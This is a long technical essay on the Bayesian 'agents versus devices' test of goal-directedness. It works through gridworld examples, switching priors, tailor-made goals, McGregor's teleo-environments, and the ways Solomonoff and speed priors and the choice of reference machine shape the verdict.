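| Up | 1% | 4% |
| Down | 10% | 77% |
| Down | 50% | 95% |
| Right | 67% | 93% |
| Right | 80% | 92% |

After the triangle turns back, an observer who assumes a fixed goal still assigns the red ball a 90% probability, because the first two moves count as much as the third. The switching prior gives those earlier moves less weight. It raises the blue ball's probability from 4% to 19% before the third move, so a single step down is enough to make the blue ball the most likely goal. The whole path scores 6.14 nats with the switching prior and 8.67 without it.

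Allowing goals to change lowers the probability assigned to a system whose goal stays constant. The probability of 50 moves without a new draw is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × 49/50, which is 1/50, so the penalty for such a system is at most 3.9 nats. The penalty for a change after move t is ln(t + 1) + ln 4, which is 4.4 nats after move 20. It is smaller for early changes, and a new draw after the first move has probability 1/2. Under the prior, the expected number of new draws over 50 moves is about 3.5, with more than half of them in the first ten moves.

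Orseau and colleagues say that a system can switch goals and still count as an agent as long as the switches are rare, and these penalties show roughly how rare. A perfectly predicted move scores 1.39 nats better than it would under the die. A goal change after move 20 therefore needs at least four well-predicted moves to make up for its penalty, and more if some of those moves have equally good alternatives. Under this prior, a triangle that picked a new balloon every two or three moves would look little better than random.

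The earlier formula for the unknown error rate counts how many moves over the whole path were optimal for a single goal, so it doesn't work with the switching prior, which allows the goal to change. Orseau and colleagues instead average the results over 50 error rates, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. This takes about 50 times as much computation, and they warn that 50 values may become too coarse after a few hundred moves.

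With the new mixture, the agent score for the fifth path falls from 92.14 to 30.30 nats, and the device score stays at 64.49. The probabilities of the individual goals also change sensibly along the path. The magenta balloon becomes unlikely from about the third move, and more so once the triangle enters a corridor at step 10, but none of the other three balloons is favored yet. After the turn, the probabilities are spread out again until the triangle enters the middle corridor, when the goal is clearly green.

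The switching prior improves the agent explanation's score by 62 nats for a penalty of only a few, which is hard to dismiss as mere flexibility. But Orseau and colleagues used it only for the path that needed it. They report that it makes little difference on the others, and its penalty is too small to overturn the results for the direct route or the detour. They did not let devices switch rules in the same way, though a device that does so is no stranger than an agent that changes its goal. Allowing it might have closed part of the 34-nat gap.

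### Random moves

For the last path, the triangle took one of the four actions at random at each of 100 steps. The device explanation has a posterior probability of 0.92. Orseau and colleagues observe that both scores are high and that random behavior is hard to explain as the work of either an agent or a device.

The paper also lists how often the triangle took each action in each context, so anyone can put the counts into the device formula and recompute the score. The last two columns of the table below give the negative log-probability of the moves, in nats, under the device formula and if all actions were equally likely.

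| Cell ahead, last move | Up, down, left, right | Devices | Fair die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, down | 2, 2, 3, 8 | 20.82 | 20.79 |
| Empty, left | 4, 5, 2, 5 | 24.10 | 22.18 |
| Empty, right | 3, 8, 4, 2 | 24.28 | 23.57 |
| Empty, up | 5, 5, 4, 2 | 24.10 | 22.18 |
| Wall, down | 4, 6, 2, 3 | 22.36 | 20.79 |
| Wall, left | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 8.93 | 8.32 |
| Wall, right | 0, 2, 5, 3 | 13.49 | 13.86 |
| Wall, up | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 3.56 | 5.55 |
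| Total | 99 moves | 141.64 | 137.24 |

The total matches the published figure exactly and is 4.4 nats worse than the die's, so the die gave these moves about 80 times the probability. The counts cover 99 moves, but for 100 the die would score 138.63, still better than either mixture. The device mixture clearly beats the die in only one context, where the triangle happened to go right all four times.

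If the observer added the die as a third hypothesis with the same prior as the other two, the die's posterior probability would be about 99%, or 95% if its score also included the probability of the hundredth move. The 0.92 for "device" therefore only indicates that it is the better of two poor explanations. The posterior does not show that both are poor, so one has to compare their scores with something outside the two classes.

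In another sense, though, "device" is the right answer. The device class allows any set of action probabilities in each context, including 1/4 for everything, so a random mover is a device. The mixture loses to the die only because it has to learn those probabilities separately for each context. For the agents, Orseau and colleagues find that the best error rate for this path is around 0.6. That makes sense if, on average, 1.6 of the four actions are optimal, since a random mover then picks an optimal one 40% of the time. But the number of optimal actions varies from cell to cell, and no single error rate makes all four actions equally likely everywhere. The agents therefore fall a little further behind the die with each move, on average, while the devices' loss from learning grows more and more slowly. A much longer random walk should push the posterior for "device" close to 1.

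### Judging the verdicts

The six paths show that the calculation works and that either class can win, sometimes by a huge margin. They can't show how often it gives a sensible answer, because there is only one path of each kind and the experimenters chose it to be typical. There is also no independent standard for a sensible answer. Orseau and colleagues appeal to the reader's sense of what looks like an agent and leave a comparison with human judgments to later work.

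Psychologists have studied similar judgments. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 264 adults saw a map of somebody going home from work by the shortest route, either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. A planner would take it, while someone acting from habit would keep to the old route. Most participants expected the shortcut, 94% of them after two repetitions and 86% after eight. In a further experiment, 51 people imagined up to 100 days of commuting. The longer the routine had lasted, the more likely they thought the person was to take the old route, but their estimates leveled off at around 50%.

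People thus seem to start out strongly in favor of a planner, whereas Orseau and colleagues start at even odds. People may be wrong to favor the planner so strongly. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most participants overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available. A measure of agency that agreed perfectly with human judgment would share this bias.

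The commuting experiment also includes a change in the map, which none of the six gridworld paths does. Habit and planning predict the same route until the shortcut opens, so only that change distinguishes them. The gridworld devices couldn't represent such a habit anyway, because it ties a turn to a place and the devices don't register where they are. Yet people do sometimes seem to think of others in terms of fixed responses. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* cites work suggesting that observers notice when somebody follows a script or habit that resembles a look-up table more than a plan.

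Jha, Huang and colleagues' *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) gives a sense of what a larger test would involve. They wrote ten programs that move a character around a gridworld, from simple patrols to a search for all the green blocks, and recorded 100 trajectories of each. Their method, ROTE, uses a language model to propose short programs that would explain the moves seen so far. It then weighs the programs by Bayes' rule, with an error rate much like the one in "Agents and Devices", and predicts the next action. It was up to 50% more accurate than competing methods, including one that infers beliefs and goals. On recordings of human players, it predicted the next move about as well as other people did.

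This is some evidence that rules can predict behavior better than goals, at least when the rules can use memory. The gridworld devices remember only their last move. But it doesn't settle which kind of explanation is better, because the two overlap. A program that looks for green blocks and plans a path to each one is a device, since it maps inputs to outputs, even though it also pursues a goal in the ordinary sense. Jha and colleagues measure how well programs predict behavior, so they don't need to decide which programs are agents.

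The list of four balloons matters at least as much as the small number of paths. Suppose the observer added a fifth goal, to keep circling in the same direction, with the same weight as the others. The general definition allows this because a utility function can depend on the whole history. Each of the circling triangle's 25 moves would then be the only optimal move, and the agent score would fall from 37.48 to 4.87 nats. The device score would stay at 18.01 nats, so the triangle, the prototype of device-like behavior, would count as an agent at odds of about half a million to one.

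## Whether every behavior can be given a goal

The comparison classified the circling triangle as an agent because someone watched it circle and then added circling to the list of goals. An observer can do the same for any behavior. If a fitting goal is always available, finding one provides no information about the system, and the classification seems to depend on who wrote the list.

### Coherence and the twitching creature

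According to the objection, every behavior is optimal for some utility function, even behavior that is not goal-directed in the ordinary sense, such as that of the falling stone. So finding a utility function that fits a system's behavior does not show that the system is goal-directed.

This reasoning comes from a debate about *coherence arguments*. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap. Starting with an apple, the trader swaps it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, and ends up with the same fruit and three cents less. According to coherence arguments, anyone who wants to avoid such losses should assign consistent numbers to outcomes and maximize their expected value. Some writers on AI have inferred from this that very capable systems will pursue goals.

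Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, rejects that inference in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Maximizing expected utility doesn't restrict behavior if the utility function can be anything. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behavior is coherent for an agent that rates that history above all others, so even the fruit trader is coherent if the trader values going around in circles.

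Shah's critics accept this premise but dispute how much follows from it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The first of the two AI Impacts articles holds that coherence pushes systems toward goal-directed behavior, even if it doesn't logically require such behavior. The premise alone is a problem for comparing agent and device explanations.

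### How to build a tailor-made goal

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) construct a goal of this kind to show that some reward function would make a machine behave as its user intends. They put all acceptable histories into a set H and reward the machine every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. As long as H isn't empty, a machine that maximizes this reward will behave acceptably. If H instead contains the histories in which a device followed its rule, the device maximizes the reward by following that rule, and so can be described as an agent.

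To give every behavior a goal, the reward has to depend on the whole history, not just on the latest action. Suppose a triangle gets a utility of 1 for every move that matches its rule and 0 for every other move. The rule takes it to an exit three moves away, where the run ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, following the rule is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A wrong turn earns 0, but it might lead to a room where the triangle can follow the same rule forever. That would be worth 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9, so an optimal agent would break the rule and take the wrong turn.

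A goal designed to fit the rule avoids this problem. It gives a utility of 1 as long as every action so far has matched the rule, and 0 forever after the first deviation. The wrong turn now has a utility of 0, so an agent that has followed the rule so far has only one optimal action, which is to keep following it.

### Goals in an imagined world

McGregor and colleagues turn this construction into a theorem. They represent a system as a *transducer*, an object that gives a probability for each possible output and then becomes another transducer, depending on the output it produced and the input it received. The definition has no base case, because every transducer leads to further ones, but a technique called coinduction makes such definitions rigorous. The observer in this framework knows the system's whole policy, not just one trajectory.

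The other half of the framework is a *teleo-environment*, which takes the system's actions and returns inputs. At each step it also produces a signal that means either "success" or "nothing". The system's goal is to maximize the probability that success occurs at least once, but the system never receives the signal.

A teleo-environment represents both a goal and a set of beliefs. It is the world the system would have to believe in for its behavior to make sense, and it may be nothing like the real one. Unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, the observer can choose the environment as well as the goal, which makes it even easier to find an explanation that fits.

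Because the signal is hidden, the system has to act as if it had not yet succeeded. Suppose that the first step brings success with probability 0.9. After a success, action A would bring another, but after a failure only action B would bring one, and the inputs don't reveal which happened. The system should choose B, even though B helps in only one case out of ten, because in the other nine it has already reached its goal and a second success adds nothing. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer may always attribute to an optimal system beliefs that are updated after each step by Bayes' rule, given the latest input and the assumption that success has not yet come. They call this *value-laden filtering*.

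### Which policies a goal can single out

Every policy is optimal for at least one teleo-environment. If success is impossible, for example, every policy has a success probability of zero, so all are equally optimal. This explanation fits any behavior, so it can't predict which one will occur. McGregor and colleagues therefore also ask which policies are uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, so that the goal and beliefs together determine what the system does. These are exactly the deterministic policies, which never leave an action to chance.

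A random policy can't be uniquely optimal. Suppose a policy tosses a coin at some point to decide between left and right. Its success probability is the average of the success probabilities of two other policies, one that always goes left at that point and one that always goes right. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so at least one of these two policies does at least as well as the coin toss.

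For the other direction, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* constructs a test for each deterministic policy. At every step, the environment picks an input at random and produces success with probability 3/4. If the system ever deviates from the policy, it enters an environment called "doom", where success never occurs. A system that follows the policy forever is certain to succeed eventually, while any other system has some chance of deviating before its first success.

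That chance can be small. Suppose there are two possible inputs, and a system deviates only at the third step, after one particular pair of inputs. That pair comes up a quarter of the time, and the probability of no success in the first three steps is 1/64. The system therefore fails with probability 1/256, which still makes it worse than a system that never deviates.

Both random elements are necessary. Random inputs ensure that the environment tests the policy in every possible situation. The success probability must be below 1 because a system that was sure to succeed at the first step could do anything afterward.

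All 281 trillion fixed rules on the larger grid pass this test of unique optimality, and so would a stone whose path follows from mechanics. A triangle that wants the red ball but chooses at random between two equally short routes fails, because its policy isn't deterministic. The test therefore separates deterministic systems from random ones, and both groups include agents and devices.

The result also depends on comparing a policy with all others, including those that need unlimited memory. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* gives the example of an absent-minded driver who wants to take the second exit of a motorway but can't remember passing the first. All exits look alike, so the driver can only choose a probability p of turning off at each one. The probability of success is (1 − p) × p, which is highest at p = 1/2. Among policies without memory, tossing a coin at each exit is therefore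 the only optimal one, although it succeeds only a quarter of the time.

McGregor and colleagues describe their theorem as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". An observer could test for any special feature in the behavior of optimal systems, but the theorem leaves only determinism. They cite Orseau and colleagues' approach as one that would have to overcome this challenge. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* goes further, questioning whether anyone can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents in this way.

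McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The framework determines which goals and beliefs are consistent with a policy, but not which are better or more natural. Any system can be said to believe that it will fail unless it does exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues suspect that this explanation would rarely if ever be fruitful, and that limits on memory and computation may help explain why.

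### What a tailor-made goal costs

Orseau and colleagues can accept the theorem, since they too hold that every physical system can be described as an agent. Their comparison depends on a goal's prior probability and how well it predicts the behavior, not on whether a fitting goal exists.

For the circling triangle, the agent score of 4.87 nats consisted of 3.26 nats for the unknown error rate and 1.61 nats for picking one goal from a list of five. The second figure is far too low, because nobody would have had a reason to include this goal in such a short list before seeing the triangle move.

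To allow tailor-made goals without first looking at the data, an observer has to include one for every rule. On the larger grid, that means 4²⁴ goals with equal weights. The circling path passes through four contexts, and one rule in 256 gives the observed action in all of them. The penalty for picking out the right goals is now ln 256, or 5.55 nats, and the agent score rises to 8.80.

This is still much better than the 18.08 nats that the formula gives for the devices, so the triangle would count as an agent at odds of about 10,000 to 1. As in the corridor, the advantage comes from differences in how the two classes model error, not from calling a rule a goal. With fixed rules and a single error rate, the devices would also score 8.80 nats, and the odds would be even.

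The result is similar if the observer gives shorter descriptions higher prior probability. A tailor-made goal has to include the entire rule, plus a statement that following it is worth 1, so the goal can't be much shorter than the rule. But AlphaGo's goal is far shorter than its list of network weights. If the prior reflects these differences in length, the comparison can therefore separate real agents from systems whose behavior fits only a tailor-made goal.

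The theorem also covers policies that no physical system could carry out. With six possible inputs and four possible actions, there are 24⁵⁸, or about 10⁸⁰, histories of 58 steps, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. A policy that assigned an arbitrary action to each history would need a table of that size. Any system that fits into the universe has a shorter description, and the model comparison is between descriptions that use a rule and descriptions that use a goal.

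### Goals that rule nothing out

A constant utility function raises the opposite problem. It is about as simple as a goal can be, and every policy is optimal for it, so one might expect it to predict any behavior better than other goals do. In that case, the experiments gave sensible results only because Orseau and colleagues picked four goals by hand.

The formula gives a different result. If all outcomes are equally good, all four actions are optimal at every step, and the agent divides its probability evenly among them. After T steps, the likelihood is

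4^(−T) / (T + 1).

A constant goal is compatible with every behavior, but it doesn't make any one more likely than another. The probability of the observed moves under this goal is the product of two factors. The first is the probability that a fair four-sided die would give the same moves. The second lowers the probability slightly, because the formula leaves the probability ε unassigned when no action is a mistake.

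The table shows how the different explanations fare on the 25 moves in circles. All figures are in nats, and lower is better.

| Explanation | Choosing the hypothesis | Predicting the moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling, added to the four balloons | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Tailor-made goals for all fixed rules | 5.5 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Fixed rules with one error rate | 5.5 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Constant utility, added to the four balloons | 1.6 | 37.9 | 39.5 |

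A utility function that is constant except in one state can still make precise predictions, but only if that state is worth more than the others. If the exceptional cell is worth less, the goal is to avoid it. Three of the four actions are optimal next to that cell, and all four are optimal everywhere else, so the goal predicts behavior hardly better than random guessing. If the cell is worth more, the goal is to reach it, and there may be only one optimal action even far away from it. The four balloons are goals of this second kind.

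The constant goal can make random behavior look like an agent's if the formula is repaired in the obvious way, by giving each action a probability of exactly 1/4 when all are equally good. The constant goal then predicts as well as the die. With it added to the four balloons, the agent explanation would score 138.85 nats on the 99 random moves that Orseau and colleagues tabulate, against 141.64 for the devices. The random walker would then be classified as an agent at odds of about 16 to 1, with a goal that favors no action over another. Under the original formula, the devices still score better, but only because the formula leaves some probability unassigned.

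### When nobody picks the goals by hand

Allowing more goals changes the result of the comparison even if every goal is fully penalized for its complexity. Suppose the observer includes, for every device, an agent with a goal tailored to produce the same behavior. Suppose also that each of these agents takes ten bits more to describe than its device, and that both kinds of hypothesis allow for errors in the same way. The agent mixture's probability is then always at least 1/1,024 of the device mixture's, so the odds for a device can never exceed 1,024 to 1, however long the triangle runs in circles. With only the four balloons as goals, the odds passed 250 million to 1 after 25 moves.

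To address a related danger, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing agents further when the prior for devices counts computation time. Another safeguard is to check which goal accounts for the posterior. If that goal only restates the device's rule, instead of being an object such as a balloon, calling the system an agent adds nothing to the device description.

A stronger remedy is to let utility depend only on the current state, so that a goal can no longer be tailored to every behavior. If the four cells of the circling path are numbered 1 to 4 in the order the triangle visits them, the triangle moves from cell 1 to cell 2 instead of back to cell 4. For this to be the only optimal move, cell 2 must be worth more than cell 4. From cell 3, the triangle moves to cell 4 instead of back to cell 2, which likewise requires cell 4 to be worth more than cell 2. No fixed goal that depends only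 on position can satisfy both conditions.

At best, such a goal makes cells 2 and 4 equally good, and cells 1 and 3 equally good. For example, the triangle might want to stay within the four cells. Every move around the loop then has an equally good alternative, so its probability is at most 1/2. Over 25 moves, the agent explanation scores at least 20.59 nats, including the penalty for the unknown error rate, while the devices score 18.08. The odds therefore still favor a device by at least 12 to 1, no matter how many goals of this kind the observer adds.

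Under the same restriction, the fruit trader's trades can no longer be justified. If utility depends only on what the trader owns, and more money is better, then spending three cents to end up with the same apple lowers the trader's utility.

However, some goals do concern the past. A night watchman who keeps walking around a building has a purpose, but no utility function over positions can express it. An observer could add to the state how long ago the watchman last checked each door, which would make the rounds a sensible way to keep those times short. But if the state records enough of the past, it becomes a history again, and a goal can again be constructed to fit any rule.

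## How priors and hypothesis classes decide the verdict

The circling triangle counts as a device if goals may depend only on its position, and as an agent if they may depend on its past. Its 25 moves are the same either way. An observer makes three choices before seeing any moves: the prior odds of agent against device, the weight of each hypothesis within its class, and the hypotheses that each class contains. All three enter the posterior odds:

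P(agent | x, y) / P(device | x, y) = P(agent) / P(device) × Σ w_u π_u(y | x) / Σ w_d d(y | x).

### What each choice can change

The prior odds are the least problematic choice, because anyone who disagrees with the even odds that Orseau and colleagues assume can substitute another number and redo the last step of the calculation.

The remaining factor, the Bayes factor, leaves out the prior odds but still depends on the prior weights within each class. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) calls this choice of prior crucial, because different priors amount to different hypotheses. Analysts usually check this dependence with a sensitivity analysis, recalculating the Bayes factor for a range of plausible priors.

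For the four balloons, equal weights already give the best goal a quarter of the total, so no other weights can raise the agent mixture's likelihood more than fourfold. The odds would still favor a device for the circling triangle by over 60 million to 1. The weights of the devices matter far more, because the action probabilities in each context can take a continuous range of values, and a prior can concentrate on a few of these values or spread thinly over all of them.

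*On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) shows through simulations that spreading a prior too thinly can make the Bayes factor favor the wrong model. The simulations generated data from one of two models and widened the prior range of that model's parameter. With a range of a million, the Bayes factor favored the wrong model every time. Larger data sets corrected the error, although nobody can say in advance how large they have to be.

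Weights also depend on how finely the observer divides the goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. In the corridor, "reach the balloon ahead", "reach the red balloon" and "reach the last cell" could all describe the same behavior. If an observer lists these as three separate goals, adds the three balloons behind the triangle, and weights all six equally, that behavior gets a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/4, and the odds for "agent" after ten steps double from 6.5 to 13.

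Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. The contents of the hypothesis classes show this most clearly. Changing the weights on the four balloons could not save the agent explanation of the circling path, but adding one more goal could.

### A rule for going straight

In the corridor, the probability of "agent" was 0.87 after ten steps toward a balloon, and it was the same for a rolling ball. Suppose the observer has seen balls before and assigns half of the device prior to a single rule, "keep going", with an unknown error rate, leaving the other half on the original device mixture.

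If every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the rule gives T steps to the right a probability of 1/(T + 1). This is also the probability under the goal of reaching the balloon ahead. If r is the weight of the rule, the new device mixture is

M_d = r / (T + 1) + (1 − r) × 6 / ((T + 1)(T + 2)(T + 3)).

For r = 1/2 and T = 10, this is 27/572, while the agent mixture is still 1/44, or 13/572. The probability of "agent" is therefore 13/40, or about 0.33.

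| Weight of "keep going" | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A longer path doesn't help distinguish the rule from the goal, because both assign the same probability to any given step. Each step therefore multiplies both posteriors by the same amount. Their ratio stays where it started, at 1/2 for the rule to 1/4 for the goal, while the probabilities of all other hypotheses shrink toward zero. In the simulations with the wide prior, more data corrected the error because the two models made different predictions. Here, an observer who began at 99 to 1 for a device would still be at about 200 to 1 after a million steps.

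The original class already contained every device that keeps going with some fixed error rate, so strictly speaking the observer has not added a hypothesis. But the class's prior was spread over all possible sets of action probabilities, and these devices fill no more of that space than a line fills of a solid block, so their combined prior weight was zero. Even a weight of one in a million would have capped the odds for "agent" at 250,000 to 1.

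A bend in the corridor separates the two hypotheses in a single move. Suppose the corridor turns left after ten steps, with the balloon around the corner, and the triangle turns too. This move has a probability of 11/12 under the goal hypothesis, but only 1/36 under the rule hypothesis, which treats it as an error. The odds for "agent" therefore rise from about 1:2 to about 12:1.

### A planner among the devices

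In Orseau and colleagues' theoretical ideal, the device class contains every computable device rather than a hand-picked list. Each device is a program, a string of bits in some fixed programming language (the *reference machine*), and each string marks its own end. A program of ℓ_d bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ_d), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. This weighting is the *Solomonoff prior*. Utility functions are also programs, and one of ℓ(u) bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(u)).

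The *invariance theorem* limits how much the seemingly arbitrary choice of language matters. A universal machine can run programs written for any other machine by using an interpreter of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that this constant does not depend on the string.

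Orseau and colleagues point out that the same theorem applies to agents. An agent hypothesis is in effect a program for a special machine with a built-in planner. The observer supplies a utility function u, and the machine outputs behavior. An ordinary universal machine can imitate this one if it first reads a planner program. If the planner is c bits long, the planner and utility function together form a program of c + ℓ(u) bits that takes a history and returns action probabilities. This program is a device, and it makes exactly the same predictions as the agent hypothesis with utility function u.

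The device class contains such a program for every goal, so

M_d(y | x) ≥ Σ 2^(−c − ℓ(u)) π_u(y | x) = 2^(−c) M_g(y | x).

The Bayes factor M_g / M_d can therefore never exceed 2^c, whatever the system does and however long the observer watches.

A planner for gridworlds might take 300 characters of code, or 2,400 bits, which would limit the odds in favor of "agent" to about 10^722 to 1. The odds could not get near that limit in fewer than about 1,200 moves, because the device class contains a very short program for the fair die, which loses only two bits per move compared with perfect prediction. The limit would hardly stop anyone from calling a system an agent, but it does change what a large lead for "agent" means. In the long run, the lead cannot exceed the length of a planner that the device class has to include in its programs and the agent class has built in.

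### When the argument applies

The derivation assumes that both priors measure a utility function in the same language and that the planner program has access to the environment. If only the agents know the map, as in the gridworld experiments, c has to include a description of the map.

The most demanding condition is that the planner is computable. It is computable on a finite grid with a known map, because a program can solve the equations for the values exactly, but it may not be in general. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, explain that the difficulty lies in ties. No program can always establish that two actions are equally good, since their values might differ in a digit the program hasn't computed yet. A planner that knows a computable environment can avoid the problem by accepting any action within a small margin of the best. The agents in "Agents and Devices"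 can't do this as they stand, because their formula divides by the number of exactly optimal actions.

Orseau and colleagues also mention a fully universal version, which would infer the goals of AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that doesn't know its environment and plans with a Solomonoff-style prior over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute AIXI's policy, even one that may revise its answer any number of times before settling. Such a program can settle on a nearly optimal version, but it gives no signal when it has done so. The device class contains no planner of this kind, so the bound doesn't carry over to the most general agents.

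### The bound in the other direction

The evidence for a device over an agent can't grow very fast either. For any deterministic device of ℓ_d bits, we can define an agent whose goal is to do what that device does. Its utility function contains the device's program and c′ more bits that turn the program into a goal. Exactly one action is optimal at each step. If the device produced the trajectory, the agent made no mistakes, and its likelihood is 1/(T + 1).

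Adding up all the deterministic devices that fit the trajectory gives

M_g(y | x) ≥ 2^(−c′) / (T + 1) × (their share of M_d).

The deterministic devices lead by at most c′ + log₂(T + 1) bits after T steps. With c′ = 10, this limit is about 20 bits after 1,000 steps, or odds of about a million to one. The logarithm comes from the agent's unknown error rate. Giving some prior weight to agents that never err would remove it, and the limit would then no longer grow with T.

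This bound holds only if goals may depend on the whole history. It also requires a deterministic device, since McGregor and colleagues proved that no goal singles out a random policy. With a universal prior, though, that result gives random-device explanations little advantage. Suppose a device chooses left or right by tossing a fair coin at every step. It gives each move a probability of 1/2, so it loses one bit per step. A tailor-made goal can list the outcomes, which also takes one bit per step, plus a few bits for the length of the list. The universal class contains all such lists before the first toss, so the gap again grows only logarithmically.

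### The constants depend on the machine

A constant number of bits hardly matters for prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when a Solomonoff predictor learns a computable sequence, changing the universal Turing machine changes the number of errors only by a constant, which is negligible over a long enough sequence. But constants matter when comparing agents with devices, because once both classes predict equally well, only the constants can decide between them.

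The odds for "agent" can never exceed 2 to 1 (a probability of 2/3) on a universal machine with a one-bit command for planning, but they have practically no limit on a universal machine where a planner takes a million bits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the same point about languages in general, because somebody could design one in which a favored answer has the code "0" and all its rivals have extremely long codes. Most people would call such a language unreasonable, but Leike and Hutter describe the choice of machine as a long-standing open question with no answer in sight.

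They also show that a bad universal prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, as long as the policy's expected reward is more than minimal. The prior gives a large weight to an environment in which the first deviation from the policy leads to zero reward forever. Until AIXI deviates, this environment produces the same observations as the rest of the prior. AIXI therefore never deviates, so it never gathers evidence against this environment. Like the observer in the straight corridor, it has data that can't separate the two hypotheses that matter.

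### Charging for computing time

Orseau and colleagues propose a *speed prior* for the devices, which lowers a program's weight if it runs for a long time. A device that contains a planner then has to pay for the planning. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a version that gives a program of ℓ bits with running time t the weight

2^(−ℓ) / t.

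This prior is computable, unlike the Solomonoff prior, although computing it takes doubly exponential time. On sequences that some program can produce in polynomial time, it makes only a logarithmic number of errors.

Dividing by t imposes a mild time penalty of log₂ t bits. A million steps of planning adds about 20 bits, and a brute-force search through all sequences of 30 moves with four actions adds 60. For a device that runs a planner, the limit on the odds rises from 2^c to 2^c × t, so the odds can grow without end, since t increases with every move.

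But t increases for every device, including those that do no planning, because any program needs at least T steps to produce T moves. The agents' weights don't depend on time. If "keep going" takes one step of computation per move, its weight in the corridor falls from 1/2 to 1/(2T). The comparison then classifies the rolling ball as an agent again, with odds of about 50 to 1 for "agent" after 100 moves, compared with 2 to 1 for "device" without the time penalty.

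Orseau and colleagues warn that if any device can be represented as an agent, everything may look like an agent, because agents can use the equation for the value of an action without a penalty. To compensate, they suggest penalizing agents, for example by giving a goal the weight 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)). They did not need this in their experiments, where the four balloons had equal weights.

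### Is the doubled penalty arbitrary?

This weight is open to the objection that it is ad hoc, since no argument supports a factor of two over some other penalty. It may also penalize genuine goals along with tailor-made ones, and so favor device explanations for the wrong reasons.

The factor of two has a precedent in Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior, which comes from a procedure that runs all programs in phases and gives each program twice as many steps in every new phase. Long programs start with fewer steps, so a program of ℓ bits that needs t steps finishes in about phase ℓ + log₂ t. The prior multiplies a weight for the phase by a weight for the program, both of which depend on the program's length. Filan and colleagues prove that the result equals 2^(−2ℓ)/t up to a constant factor.

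Orseau and colleagues cite both speed priors without saying which one they mean, and the effect of the doubling depends on the choice. The table compares each agent with a device that makes the same predictions. The comparisons assume that a planner takes 1,000 bits and a million steps, that a rule takes 500 bits and a billion steps, and that a tailor-made goal is ten bits longer than its rule. The figures show the agent's lead in bits, and negative figures mean the device has more weight.

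| Goal | Goals 2^(−ℓ), devices 2^(−ℓ)/t | Goals 2^(−2ℓ), devices 2^(−ℓ)/t | Goals 2^(−2ℓ), devices 2^(−2ℓ)/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 20 bits | 1,020 | 1,000 | 2,020 |
| Honest, 3,000 bits | 1,020 | −1,980 | 2,020 |
| Tailor-made, 510 bits | 20 | −490 | 10 |

Without the doubling, the tailor-made goal beats the rule it copies, which is the problem Orseau and colleagues describe. The doubling fixes this if the devices have the prior of Filan and colleagues, but the genuine 3,000-bit goal then loses too, however well the system pursues it. A genuine goal keeps its lead only if it is shorter than the planner plus the penalty for planning time. If the devices have Schmidhuber's prior, long genuine goals keep their lead, but the tailor-made goal again beats the rule it copies, because the doubling now applies to both sides and no longer offsets the tailor-made goal's advantage.

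So the charge of bias is right for one of the two priors, and for the other the penalty is ineffective. The bias would be significant. A balloon is a goal with a short description, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable account of what a human being wants, and of how people fall short of it, contains a great deal of information. People might therefore be among the first agents to be reclassified as devices.

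Applying the time penalty to both sides would be more even-handed. A real goal would then score about c bits better than the device that contains a planner, regardless of the goal's length, and a tailor-made goal would score about c′ bits worse than its rule. But the time terms would cancel, so the interpreter argument would again apply in full.

A complexity penalty on both the agent and device explanations would not rule out tailor-made goals either. Armstrong and Mindermann study a related problem, in which an observer knows a person's policy and tries to split it into a reward function and a planner that need not be rational. The simplest splits they find include a planner that ignores the reward and carries out the policy, and a greedy planner whose reward is for following the policy. Counting computation time doesn't help, because a planner can check whether a reward function is only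 a wrapper around a rule and, if so, run the rule directly, which takes hardly any longer than running the rule alone.

### Priors fitted to the observer

Orseau and colleagues also mention, in a single sentence, a prior that depends on the observer's background knowledge and computational limits. Such a prior would give the arbitrary constants a meaning, because the reference machine would represent the knowledge and abilities a particular observer already has. For example, someone who plans every day already has a planner, so its length wouldn't be counted again, and someone who knows mechanics already has a short description of a falling stone.

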